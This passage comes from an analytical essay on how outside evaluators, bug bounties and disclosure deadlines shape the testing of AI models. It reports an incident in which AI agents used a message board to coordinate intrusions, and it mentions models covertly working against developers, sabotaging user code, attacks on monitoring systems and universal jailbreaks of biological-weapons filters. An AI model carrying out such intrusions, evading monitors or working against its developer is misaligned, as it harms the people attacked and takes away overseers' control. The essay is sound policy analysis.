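OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. The two sides negotiated how the report would describe the redactions. If they had been unable to agree on an important redaction, a statement at the top of the report would have disclosed it. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also removed some context on how it had trained and used the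 internal model behind about 95% of the agents. This context was a trade secret, but it might have helped outsiders judge how likely another such incident was.

The prospect of publication seems to have improved the investigation. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, but after the investigators' drafts noted gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all. During the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can't show how many agents saw the messages and declined to join in. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. OpenAI had a reason to supply them, because otherwise the report would have listed the gaps.

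The report also shows a drawback of depending on the developer. The investigators edited its "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after OpenAI's feedback. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues wrote that their awareness that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting, though they stood by their substantive claims. Even an evaluator that cared only about harm to strangers could soften a report if it thought that a harsher one would end investigations at other companies too.

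### What evaluators asked for and what they got

By mid-October, more than 200 people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter calls for evaluators to have access equal to that of highly privileged employees, full editorial control and the ability to speak directly to company boards. Companies could request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The letter also calls for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue after an unflattering report, which in the model means a smaller L.

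Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. By October 8, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

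On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

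Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, including SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Testing a newcomer's discretion before trusting it with secrets is reasonable, but it makes the right to publish freely a reward that the developer grants after seeing the evaluator's work. If SecureBio valued promotion at $1 million, and a harsh review reduced its chances by 20 percentage points, L would again be $200,000.

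OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers. Under the terms, quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and its two reports will include the questions it couldn't assess.

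Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so. This rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes. But asking for attestation reveals to OpenAI what an employee has been saying, and with few approved contacts, it might not be hard to guess which employee.

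Critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors' access can include source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. That is much more than the single connection to a model that many outside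 testers have.

| Arrangement | What can the developer stop? | Can the evaluator reveal redactions? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Any publication | No stated right |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | Use of its non-public information | Yes, but METR noted only the most relevant |
| Monitoring test at OpenAI | Everything beyond a broad summary | No |
| Hugging Face investigation | Use of non-public information | Yes |
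| SecureBio at Anthropic | Any publication | Publication needs approval |
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow categories | Yes, and METR can dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, unconfirmed employee accounts | Yes, including the effect on conclusions |

Readers also need to know about the evaluator's own interests. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AEF-1 standard's checklist for asking only whether staff work for the developer during the evaluation. An evaluator who has just left the company or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in such job talks. The journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake,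 AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it when assessing OpenAI, but would not bar Goodfire from doing the assessment.

### Three dismissals

In early October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had helped with the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR. OpenAI said an internal investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

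The researchers give a different account. Korbak says a manager told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking intellectual property. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three said in a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

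OpenAI replied that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. Its statement appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). OpenAI did not say what the further breach was, so outsiders can't judge between the two accounts.

The dismissals could affect evaluators' work whichever account is right. Employees who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell outsiders as little as possible, and evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. If this caution reduced λ from 0.02 to 0.015, the nonprofit would work for 88 days instead of 80, but its chance of finding the flaw would fall from 0.80 to 0.73. A clear written rule on what staff may share with evaluators would prevent much of this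 caution and protect OpenAI's secrets better than an unexplained dismissal.

### Ninety days to fix it

People in software security have argued for decades about when to publish flaws. Publishing a flaw at once gives attackers a head start, but a researcher who reports it privately and waits for a fix may never get one. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the vendor first and publishes after an agreed time. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made a 90-day deadline well known. The deadline creates the difference in embarrassment that α depends on, because a vendor that ships a patch in time can announce the flaw and the fix together.

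Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) measured how disclosing a flaw affects how soon the vendor patches it. They combined records from the CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, with those of SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. If a vendor had not yet released a patch, disclosure raised its chance of doing so at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws and to flaws that CERT handled, and open-source vendors responded faster than others.

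A vendor with an even chance of patching a secret flaw within 90 days would patch about 82% of flaws in that time if its chance of patching were two and a half times as high at every moment. In the worked example, raising uptake (α) from 0.5 to 0.82 would increase the nonprofit's effort from 80 days to 105.

This evidence applies only roughly to deadlines, because Arora and colleagues studied what happens after a flaw becomes public, while a deadline works mainly by making vendors act beforehand. The disclosures also weren't random. People may be quicker to publish flaws that attackers are already using, which vendors would hurry to fix anyway. But a second dataset gave consistent results, and the effect is large enough that considerable bias would not eliminate it.

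### Flaws that have no patch

The comparison favours AI in one respect, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once, while a software patch protects only the people who install it. Developers can't do this for models with downloadable weights, like gpt-oss.

Fixing the flaw may take much longer, however. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can usually replace it, and an AI developer may be able to block a particular jailbreak with a filter in a day. But to remove a tendency to deceive, the developer might have to retrain the model and then check whether the retraining removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it. Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said at a 2024 workshop that because AI systems are probabilistic, it is hard to identify precisely what harm they do and how, and therefore hard to prevent it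 (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024).

A single deadline would therefore be too long for some flaws and impossible to meet for others. Evaluators could ask for temporary protection within days, such as a filter or closer monitoring, and for a public plan at 90 days if the permanent fix isn't ready. A developer that had restricted the dangerous feature could keep the details private for longer. For a flaw found before release, the obvious deadline is the release, because until then the developer can wait. That doesn't help with models that the developer already uses internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

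Deadlines are also harder to set for a flaw that several companies' models share. Suppose three developers learn of the same jailbreak on the same day and each has an 82% chance of fixing it within 90 days. If those chances are independent, there is only about a 55% chance that all three will fix it in time. Publishing on day 90 would often expose the customers of at least one developer, while waiting for the slowest would remove the pressure on all of them. Telling more developers also increases the risk of a leak. An evaluator's contract with one developer may forbid it to warn the others.

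The biggest difference is that an evaluator of an unreleased model depends on the developer for access. A security researcher can buy a copy of a program, take it apart and publish when the deadline passes, even if the vendor objects. The evaluator works on the developer's systems under a contract the developer wrote. It can't credibly threaten to publish on day 90 if the contract forbids it or if the developer can refuse to invite it next time.

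### Protecting uninvited testers

Researchers who test public AI models without an invitation are closer to the software researcher's position, but companies can suspend their accounts or sue them. In March 2024, more than 200 researchers signed a letter saying that companies applied rules against misuse so broadly that they discouraged safety work. The signatories asked for a "safe harbor" for responsible testing and direct channels to report flaws, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules, and a technical one is a promise not to suspend their accounts.

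The two protections cover different costs. A lawsuit usually follows publication, so the threat of one acts like L. A company can suspend an account during the search itself, because the tester has to type the requests that the company's filters look for. That risk makes each day of work more expensive. If each day carried a 0.5% chance of losing an account worth $100,000 to the tester's research, a day would cost $2,500 instead of $2,000, and the tester in the example would stop after 69 days. A promise not to suspend the account would restore the other 11 days and cost the company very little.

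In March 2025, Longpre and colleagues went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposing standard reports for AI flaws and rules of conduct for researchers, so that developers could reproduce and rank the flaws more easily. They also called for developers to run disclosure programmes that covered a broad range of flaws and included legal safe harbours, and for shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it might affect.

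The third proposal would help most when a finding concerns several developers, since a tester would no longer have to find a contact at each company and negotiate separate deadlines. The second matters most for effort. But a developer can still ignore a well-formatted report, so these measures raise α only if somebody eventually publishes. Safe harbours protect people who use a public product and follow the rules, but they offer little to an embedded evaluator that wants to reveal something it learned under a confidentiality agreement, or to an employee who talks to such an evaluator.

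### Does publicity reward drama?

The pursuit of reputation, like a bounty, could draw evaluators towards alarming discoveries and away from more useful work. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance complained in 2024 that outsiders could only have an impact through "gotcha" moments that embarrassed a company. In theory the distortion could be large. In the earlier example with two flaws, a $500,000 prize offered only for the easy jailbreak pulled 20 days of work away from the serious flaw, and press coverage worth the same amount would have the same effect.

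METR's record is a partial test of whether evaluators care mainly about headlines, because METR depends on its reputation and publishes a lot. It posted 17 updates on its website between late October 2025 and early November 2026, ten of which assessed a particular developer's models, safeguards or arguments. Of these ten, six reviewed a developer's methods or written reasoning, two summarised tests of new models, and two described attacks on monitoring systems. METR probably does not care mainly about headlines, since it spends so much of its time on the wording of risk reports.

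The list leaves out some of METR's best-known work, including the *Frontier Risk Report* and the Hugging Face investigation, and doesn't show how many days each project took. METR also has donors who understand the dull work, which a start-up seeking customers or a lone researcher may not have. So the evidence shows that an evaluator can resist the pull of publicity, but we can infer little from it about whether most do.

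The Hugging Face report also suggests that published findings can be both dramatic and useful. It was probably the most dramatic thing METR and Redwood had published, and Altman promised evaluators employee-like access after its details came out. The attack, which OpenAI had already disclosed, must have accounted for much of the pressure on OpenAI. Still, the report described the agents' reasoning and cooperation in detail that OpenAI might not have volunteered.

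METR disclosed that it left out weak but unflattering claims, avoided comparisons, and edited for tone at a developer's request, which suggests that evaluators who depend on access tend to understate their findings. The opposite risk, that evaluators exaggerate to gain publicity, should be greatest among uninvited testers, who have no access to lose and often no other way to get a developer's attention. Working channels for reporting flaws would reduce this risk, because a tester whose private report leads to a fix has less need for publicity.

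Evaluators can also commit in advance to what they will publish. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's wherever disclosure is appropriate, and issues corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind. An evaluator that publishes the outcome of every assessment, including those that found nothing, is less able to select only the frightening ones. Canada's ISED advises evaluators to make maximum transparency the default, but an evaluator whose contract requires approval for each publication can't promise that.

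## What software bug bounties show

Netscape, an early browser maker, began paying outsiders for flaws in its software in 1995 (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, 2023). Many companies and some government agencies now run such bug bounties. Their long record shows how people search when they earn money only for what they find, and what happens when the company receiving the reports is slow or disputes them.

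### From posting to payment

A company starts by publishing the programme's scope, which lists the products outsiders may attack and the kinds of flaw that count. It usually adds a table of rewards by severity and a promise not to sue anyone who follows the rules. Some large companies run their own programmes. Others use a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which attracts bug hunters (people who look for flaws to earn rewards), receives their reports and often checks them first.

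A hunter who finds a flaw reports it privately, with enough detail for the company to reproduce it. In a step called triage, staff check whether the flaw is real and within scope, look for earlier reports of it and grade its severity, often on a ten-point scale called CVSS. The company pays the hunter, fixes the flaw and may later let the hunter publish the details.

Only the first valid report of a flaw earns anything. If two hunters find the same flaw a day apart, the second gets nothing, even if she did everything right and her report is clearer. The rule makes sense for the company, because a second report adds little and paying for duplicates would tempt hunters to share flaws with their friends.

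Slow fixes make duplicate reports more common. Until the company repairs a known flaw, other hunters can keep wasting time finding it. Six of the 24 hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed linked duplicates to companies that take too long to fix flaws.

In theory, paying hunters per finding keeps them searching even when developers fix few of the flaws they report, but duplicates weaken this effect. Suppose the easier jailbreak in the example with two flaws, which takes ten days to find on average, earns a $50,000 bounty. A hunter who cares only about money and whose time costs $2,000 a day would search for about nine days if she were sure to be first. If half of her findings were already known but unfixed, and so earned nothing, her expected bounty would fall to $25,000 and she would search for about two days.

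### The race between hunters and criminals

*Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2026) models a bounty as a race between expert hunters and criminals to find severe flaws. The software vendor first chooses a release date and two rewards, one for severe flaws and one for minor ones. Expert hunters and criminals then decide how hard to look for severe flaws, while less skilled hunters look only for minor ones. A hunter who finds a severe flaw first gets the bounty and some reputation, while a criminal who does so gets whatever the flaw is worth in ransom or stolen data.

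If N people are racing for a severe flaw, the main version of the model gives each of them this chance of winning:

(1/N) × (1 + own effort − average effort of the others)

With N hunters in the race, each extra unit of effort raises a hunter's chance of winning by 1/N, however hard the others search. Hunters therefore search less when more rivals join, but don't change their effort when the same rivals search harder.

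In an alternative version, a hunter's chance of winning is her share of everyone's total effort. This follows if each hunter's chance of having found the flaw grows over time along the same kind of curve as in the worked example. How much a hunter gains from extra effort now depends on her rivals' effort. If her rivals' efforts add up to 1, doubling her own from 1 to 2 raises her chance from 50% to 67%. If they add up to 9, it raises her chance only from 10% to 18%. Gal-Or and colleagues mostly use the additive version because it is easier to solve, and they regard the two as qualitatively similar.

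In the additive version, the vendor's best bounty for a severe flaw rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar the vendor would lose in an attack. It falls by 50 cents for every dollar the reputation gained is worth to a hunter, so a vendor can save money by giving public credit. If AI tools make searching easier for criminals but not for hunters, the best bounty goes up.

The vendor counts only its own losses. If an attack does $10 million of harm and the vendor bears a fifth of it, the formula gives a bounty $4 million lower than if the vendor bore all of it. The main model also assumes that a hunter's report prevents the attack, which amounts to an uptake rate of 1.

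### Why a bounty can bring the release forward

Gal-Or and colleagues find that whenever a bounty is worth offering in their main model, the vendor releases its software earlier than it would without one, because flaws left in the software cost it less.

Suppose an attack would cost the vendor $20 million, and criminals would have a 60% chance of finding a remaining flaw first if there were no bounty. The flaw would then cost the vendor $12 million on average. A $500,000 bounty lowers the criminals' chance to 40% and the average cost to $8.3 million, including the reward. If another week of testing would cut the chance of a flaw from 10% to 9%, that week is worth $120,000 without the bounty and $83,000 with it. A vendor that loses $100,000 in sales for each week of delay would test for another week without the bounty but release immediately with it.

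If an attack does $100 million of harm in total and the vendor bears a fifth of it, the extra week is worth $400,000 to society even with the bounty in place. The vendor releases too early, but the bounty still leaves the public better off because it lowers the average harm from $5.4 million to $4 million.

Gal-Or and colleagues' result depends on the vendor checking reports and shipping fixes quickly, and it can disappear if fixes are slow. They don't claim that bounties can replace testing before release. A bounty is a poor reason for an AI developer that acts on only some findings to shorten pre-deployment evaluation, because others can still find and exploit the flaws it leaves unfixed.

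### Why hunters move on

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had paid by February 2016. It found that each further bug a hunter finds in a programme tends to bring more money, but the chance of finding it falls faster than the reward rises. Within one programme, a hunter's total reward after k bugs grows roughly as k to the power 1.40, while the chance of finding that many falls as k to the power −1.85. Finding ten bugs brings about 25 times the money of finding one but is only 1.4% as likely, so the expected payoff is about a third as large.

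Hunters who spread their work widely do better. Across all 35 programmes, the expected payoff for ten bugs is about one and a half times that for one. Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours worked, so these figures don't measure hourly earnings.

Discoveries also slow down after a programme opens. On the average trend, a programme receives about 40% as many valid reports in its tenth week as in its first, partly because the easy bugs are gone and partly because hunters leave. In the simpler versions of Maillart and colleagues' regression, each new programme launched in a month was associated with 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports that month at each existing one. They had expected older programmes to lose the most, but these lost less than younger ones, perhaps because the hunters most likely to leave had already left.

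Their other main result is that doubling the number of hunters slightly more than doubles the number of bugs found. They conclude that each person can find only a limited number of bugs with their particular skills before getting stuck. In the worked example, λ stays constant until the evaluator finds the flaw. If Maillart and colleagues are right, λ falls as an evaluator runs out of ideas, and adding a new person may be more useful than another month of work from the same one.

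Gal-Or and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice for private programmes, where the vendor chooses whom to invite. Their formula recommends about five experts if the vendor expects ten criminals, and about 50 if it expects 100. They limit the number because each additional expert reduces the others' chances of winning, so the others put in less effort. However, the experts in their main model all have the same skills, so inviting another adds effort but no new ideas. The evidence from HackerOne favours larger groups, though hunters may also choose programmes that have more bugs to find.

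### Slow answers and disputed grades

Akgul and colleagues had 56 bug bounty hunters list whatever affected their decisions, then had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 people to find out why those factors mattered.

The hunters rated money as the greatest benefit, followed by learning and enjoyment. Reputation came second to last, ahead only of rewards such as free merchandise, although earlier researchers had thought it might matter as much as money. Hunters may understate their desire for fame, but the result is a reason not to assume that r is large for everybody. When choosing a programme, hunters cared most about its scope, mainly because a wide scope gives them more chances to find something.

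The hunters' biggest complaint was slow or missing replies. The second was an unexpected response, usually a lower reward than they thought they had earned. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a company's assessment of a bug. Five suspected that companies sometimes trick hunters to avoid paying them. Two said they might leave a potential bug unreported to avoid an argument over scope.

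Hunters can ask the platform to mediate, but the company generally has the last word. Eight interviewees viewed mediation negatively and five positively. Four thought platforms side with the companies that pay them, a worry people also have about evaluators paid by developers.

These complaints expose a weakness in the earlier calculation, in which a payment of $500,000 per finding led the evaluator to search for 80 days at any uptake rate. That result holds only if the company judges reports honestly, and a company that doesn't want to fix a flaw has an obvious reason to reject the report. If the company wrongly rejected half of the valid reports, the expected payment per valid finding would fall to $250,000 and the evaluator would search for 46 days.

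The surveys reached people who were active in bounties, so they probably understate the problems that drive hunters away. They also suggest that few people can live on bounty income. Of the 115 people in the larger survey who reported their yearly bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000.

### Bounties for AI models

AI developers have used bounties mainly to find universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's bounties have targeted its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples generated from a written list of rules about what the model may discuss. In an early test, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the test over two months.

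In February 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge with eight levels, each based on a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later offered up to $25,000 to bounty hunters who broke an updated filter on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

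Anthropic now has a standing programme, described in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026). People apply to join, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of secret questions about biological threats. They also get free access to a copy of the latest model with its filters in place, which cuts the cost of searching for flaws and presumably means they don't risk having their accounts suspended.

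OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a reward to the first person to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced this to five biology questions. In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward (OpenAI, 2026).

A separate OpenAI programme accepts reports of dangers that are not conventional security flaws. One example is text planted by an attacker that reliably hijacks a user's AI agent. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

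| Bounty | What earns the top reward | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, filter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One jailbreak that answers all ten questions | $15,000 |
| Anthropic's public challenge with HackerOne, 2025 | First to pass eight levels with one jailbreak | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, updated filter on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A verified universal jailbreak | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, standing programme, 2026 | A new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed biological information | $35,000 |
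| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | First prompt to clear all ten questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, 2026 | First prompt to clear all five questions | $25,000, later $50,000 |
| OpenAI, standing programme, 2026 | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 or later models | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, safety bounty, 2026 | A severe, reproducible flaw with suggested remedies | $7,500 |

These bounties can be very cheap for the developer. At $2,000 per eight-hour day, the 3,000 hours in Anthropic's early test would cost $750,000, or 50 times the top reward. Most participants can't have valued their time that highly. They averaged about 16 hours each, and many probably took part for enjoyment or to learn, which are reasons the hunters in the survey gave.

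Enthusiasm may not be enough to motivate searches for harder flaws. A hunter who cares only about money would not start looking for the flaw in the worked example for less than $100,000. Even OpenAI's $50,000 reward is half that. For the ten-day jailbreak, doubling the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 lengthens the search from about two days to nine.

### Reports written by AI

AI tools help bug hunters find flaws, but they also let anyone produce a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. Bugcrowd said its queue of reports had grown by 334% in three weeks (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026, *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*). The maintainer of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports.

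Others kept their programmes and made reporting harder. GitHub began requiring a working demonstration of each bug. Immunefi limited new hunters to one report a day until they had earned a reward, and Cantina required a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam. The Node.js project stopped accepting reports from people with no track record on HackerOne.

Such rules can also keep out good hunters. The security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys to some programmes, whose staff closed the reports without payment because they wanted proof that the keys could be exploited. Getting that proof would have required a real attack.

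Oyama and colleagues extended the model of Gal-Or and colleagues to include the vendor's cost of processing reports and the cost that anti-spam rules impose on hunters. Hunters join only if they expect to gain more than the rules cost them. Criminals don't submit reports, so they don't bear this cost. Oyama and colleagues used the ratio version of the race because in the additive version criminals wouldn't change their effort when hunters changed theirs.

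In the main numerical example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert hunters from about 26 to nine, against ten criminals. If reports cost nothing to process, the vendor's costs rise by 9%, because criminals find more of the bugs first. If processing is expensive enough, the vendor saves more on triage than it loses to criminals. The rules hurt vendors with the most to lose from an attack the most. When an attack costs about three times as much as in the main example and processing is free, the rules add nine times as much to the vendor's costs, partly because all the hunters leave.

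In the main example, a vendor gains nothing from the rules if it adjusts its bounty whenever they change, because it could have gotten fewer reports by offering less money.

The platform might not notice that the vendor is becoming less safe, because the platform's figures for success per hunter improve. Each remaining hunter's chance of winning a given race rises from 1.7% to 2.3%.

The model's largest gap is that it leaves out spam. The number of reports depends only on how hard genuine experts search, so the model omits the main benefit of anti-spam rules. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this, and that hunters and criminals may be looking for different flaws. They cite RAND research in which both sides found the same flaw in under 1% of cases within 90 days, though the figure reached about 40% over 14 years. If the two groups rarely look for the same flaw, losing hunters matters less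 than the model implies.

The analysis is therefore more useful for showing a hidden drawback than for judging any particular rule. AI developers' bounties have the same drawback, because applications, vetting and non-disclosure agreements take up the time of researchers who want to help, while someone trying to misuse the model can just open an account. Vetting is probably still worthwhile when a successful report contains information about biological weapons.

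### Where AI models differ from software

**Secrecy before release.** An ordinary bounty invites thousands of strangers to attack a product already on sale, but developers keep unreleased models secret. Private bounties solve part of this problem. Anthropic gave selected hunters early access to unreleased safeguards, and did so again for the updated filter on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In that second test, though, the public could already use the model, and only the filter was new. Letting 183 people spend two months with an unreleased model would put its secrecy at much greater risk and cause a long delay.

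It is often possible to say whether a programmer has fixed a faulty line of code, but this is harder with a jailbreak, because a fix may block only some attempts. In July 2026 Anthropic restored access to its Fable 5 model, after a jailbreak technique had led the US government to impose export controls. Its new filter blocks that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). If 1% of attempts still got through, independently of one another, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

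Grading is just as difficult. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. It has begun to develop a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score capability gain, breadth of that gain, ease of weaponisation and discoverability (Quartz, 2026).

Severity also changes over time. IT Brief New Zealand describes a software flaw that would have been a major gain for attackers before it became public, but gives them nothing new now that ordinary scanners can find it. If a hunter spent an extra month perfecting a report, its grade could fall sharply. Software hunters already complain about grading when there is a standard scale. Anthropic's standing programme pays on a sliding scale at the company's sole discretion, which leaves much more room for disputes.

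Proof of a flaw in an AI safeguard can be dangerous to write down. GitHub can reasonably ask for a working demonstration of a bug, but the equivalent for a biological safeguard is a set of detailed answers about making a weapon. Anthropic keeps its questions secret and forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them.

This is sensible for biology, but it removes two useful features of software bounties. Hunters can learn from each other, and 18 of the 24 interviewed by Akgul and colleagues said they studied other people's published reports. Publication deadlines also put pressure on developers. Anthropic's hunters need its permission to publish, so outsiders can't easily tell how many winning jailbreaks it has dealt with.

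Someone who discovered that a model occasionally sabotages its user's code might earn nothing from OpenAI's safety bounty if nobody knew how to train this out. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI considers flaws outside the bounty's listed categories case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". To earn the top reward, a researcher must also recommend remedies.

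Like the 14-day limit on METR's recommendations for gpt-oss, the rule steers people away from flaws that need research to fix, which may be the most important to know about early.

Bug bounties pay people for finding flaws, not for showing that a system is sound. A hunter who searches carefully for 80 days and finds nothing earns nothing, so she has no financial reason to record what she tried.

A developer can still learn something from a prize that nobody wins if it knows how hard people searched. Anthropic reported that attacks on the next version of its classifiers took more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, and turned up one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Those hours amount to about 212 working days, and on the worked example's curve, a search that long would miss the flaw only 1.4% of the time. But the curve assumes that every day is equally productive, and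 many of the attempts may have been variations on the same few ideas.

An outsider's informed agreement can be as useful as the discovery of a problem. METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's reasoning about automated AI research but agreed that the risk was very low. A bounty might have paid METR for its objections but not for its agreement.

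## What happens when several evaluators compete

A bug bounty can attract hundreds of hunters, but a new AI model usually gets only a handful of outside evaluators, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Depending on what the evaluators want, a second or third may add nothing to the total amount of searching or may push it past the point where more is worthwhile. If they want the developer's business, competition can also make them lenient.

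### Evaluators who care about harm

Suppose N identical evaluators look for the flaw in the worked example, and their working days add up to E. The chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − exp(−λE). If they care only about avoiding harm, then at α = 0.5 each values the discovery at $500,000, whoever makes it. One more day of anyone's work raises the chance of a discovery by about λ exp(−λE), so they all stop when

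λ × $500,000 × exp(−λE) = $2,000

The number of evaluators doesn't appear in this equation, so the total stays at about 80 days however many there are. Two evaluators who share the work equally do 40 days each. Unequal splits are also stable. For example, if everyone knows that one evaluator will do all 80 days, the others have no reason to start. The chance of finding the flaw stays at 0.80, and the best total for society stays at 196 days.

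In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian analysed this kind of free riding among people who maintain a computer system whose reliability depends on their combined effort. The person with the most to gain relative to their costs does all the work. If everyone is identical, total effort stays the same as the group grows, even though the best total rises because more people benefit from the system. In the evaluator example the best total doesn't rise, since hiring another evaluator doesn't put more people in danger.

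Suppose one of two nonprofits gives avoided harm a fifth of its full weight instead of a tenth. That nonprofit would work for 115 days. Another day of work would then be worth only $1,000 to the other nonprofit, so the other would do nothing.

The total amount of testing can also depend on who commits first. If the keener nonprofit announces that it won't test this model, the other will do 80 days. The keener one then gets an 80% chance of a discovery for free, and it values that chance at $800,000. Doing 115 days itself would leave it with about $670,000 after costs, so it stays out, and total effort falls from 115 days to 80. Varian concludes that whoever wants the most reliable system should make the person with the least to gain move first. A developer that signs up evaluators one at a time could therefore start with the least enthusiastic.

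Extra evaluators can even make things worse. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that free riding can make a system with more redundant checkers less reliable than one with fewer. Extra evaluators also cost more if each has to learn the AI system. Suppose every evaluator in the example needs ten days of preparation, costing $20,000. If three shared the 80 days equally, each would gain only about $17,000 from its search, so at least one would be better off not taking part.

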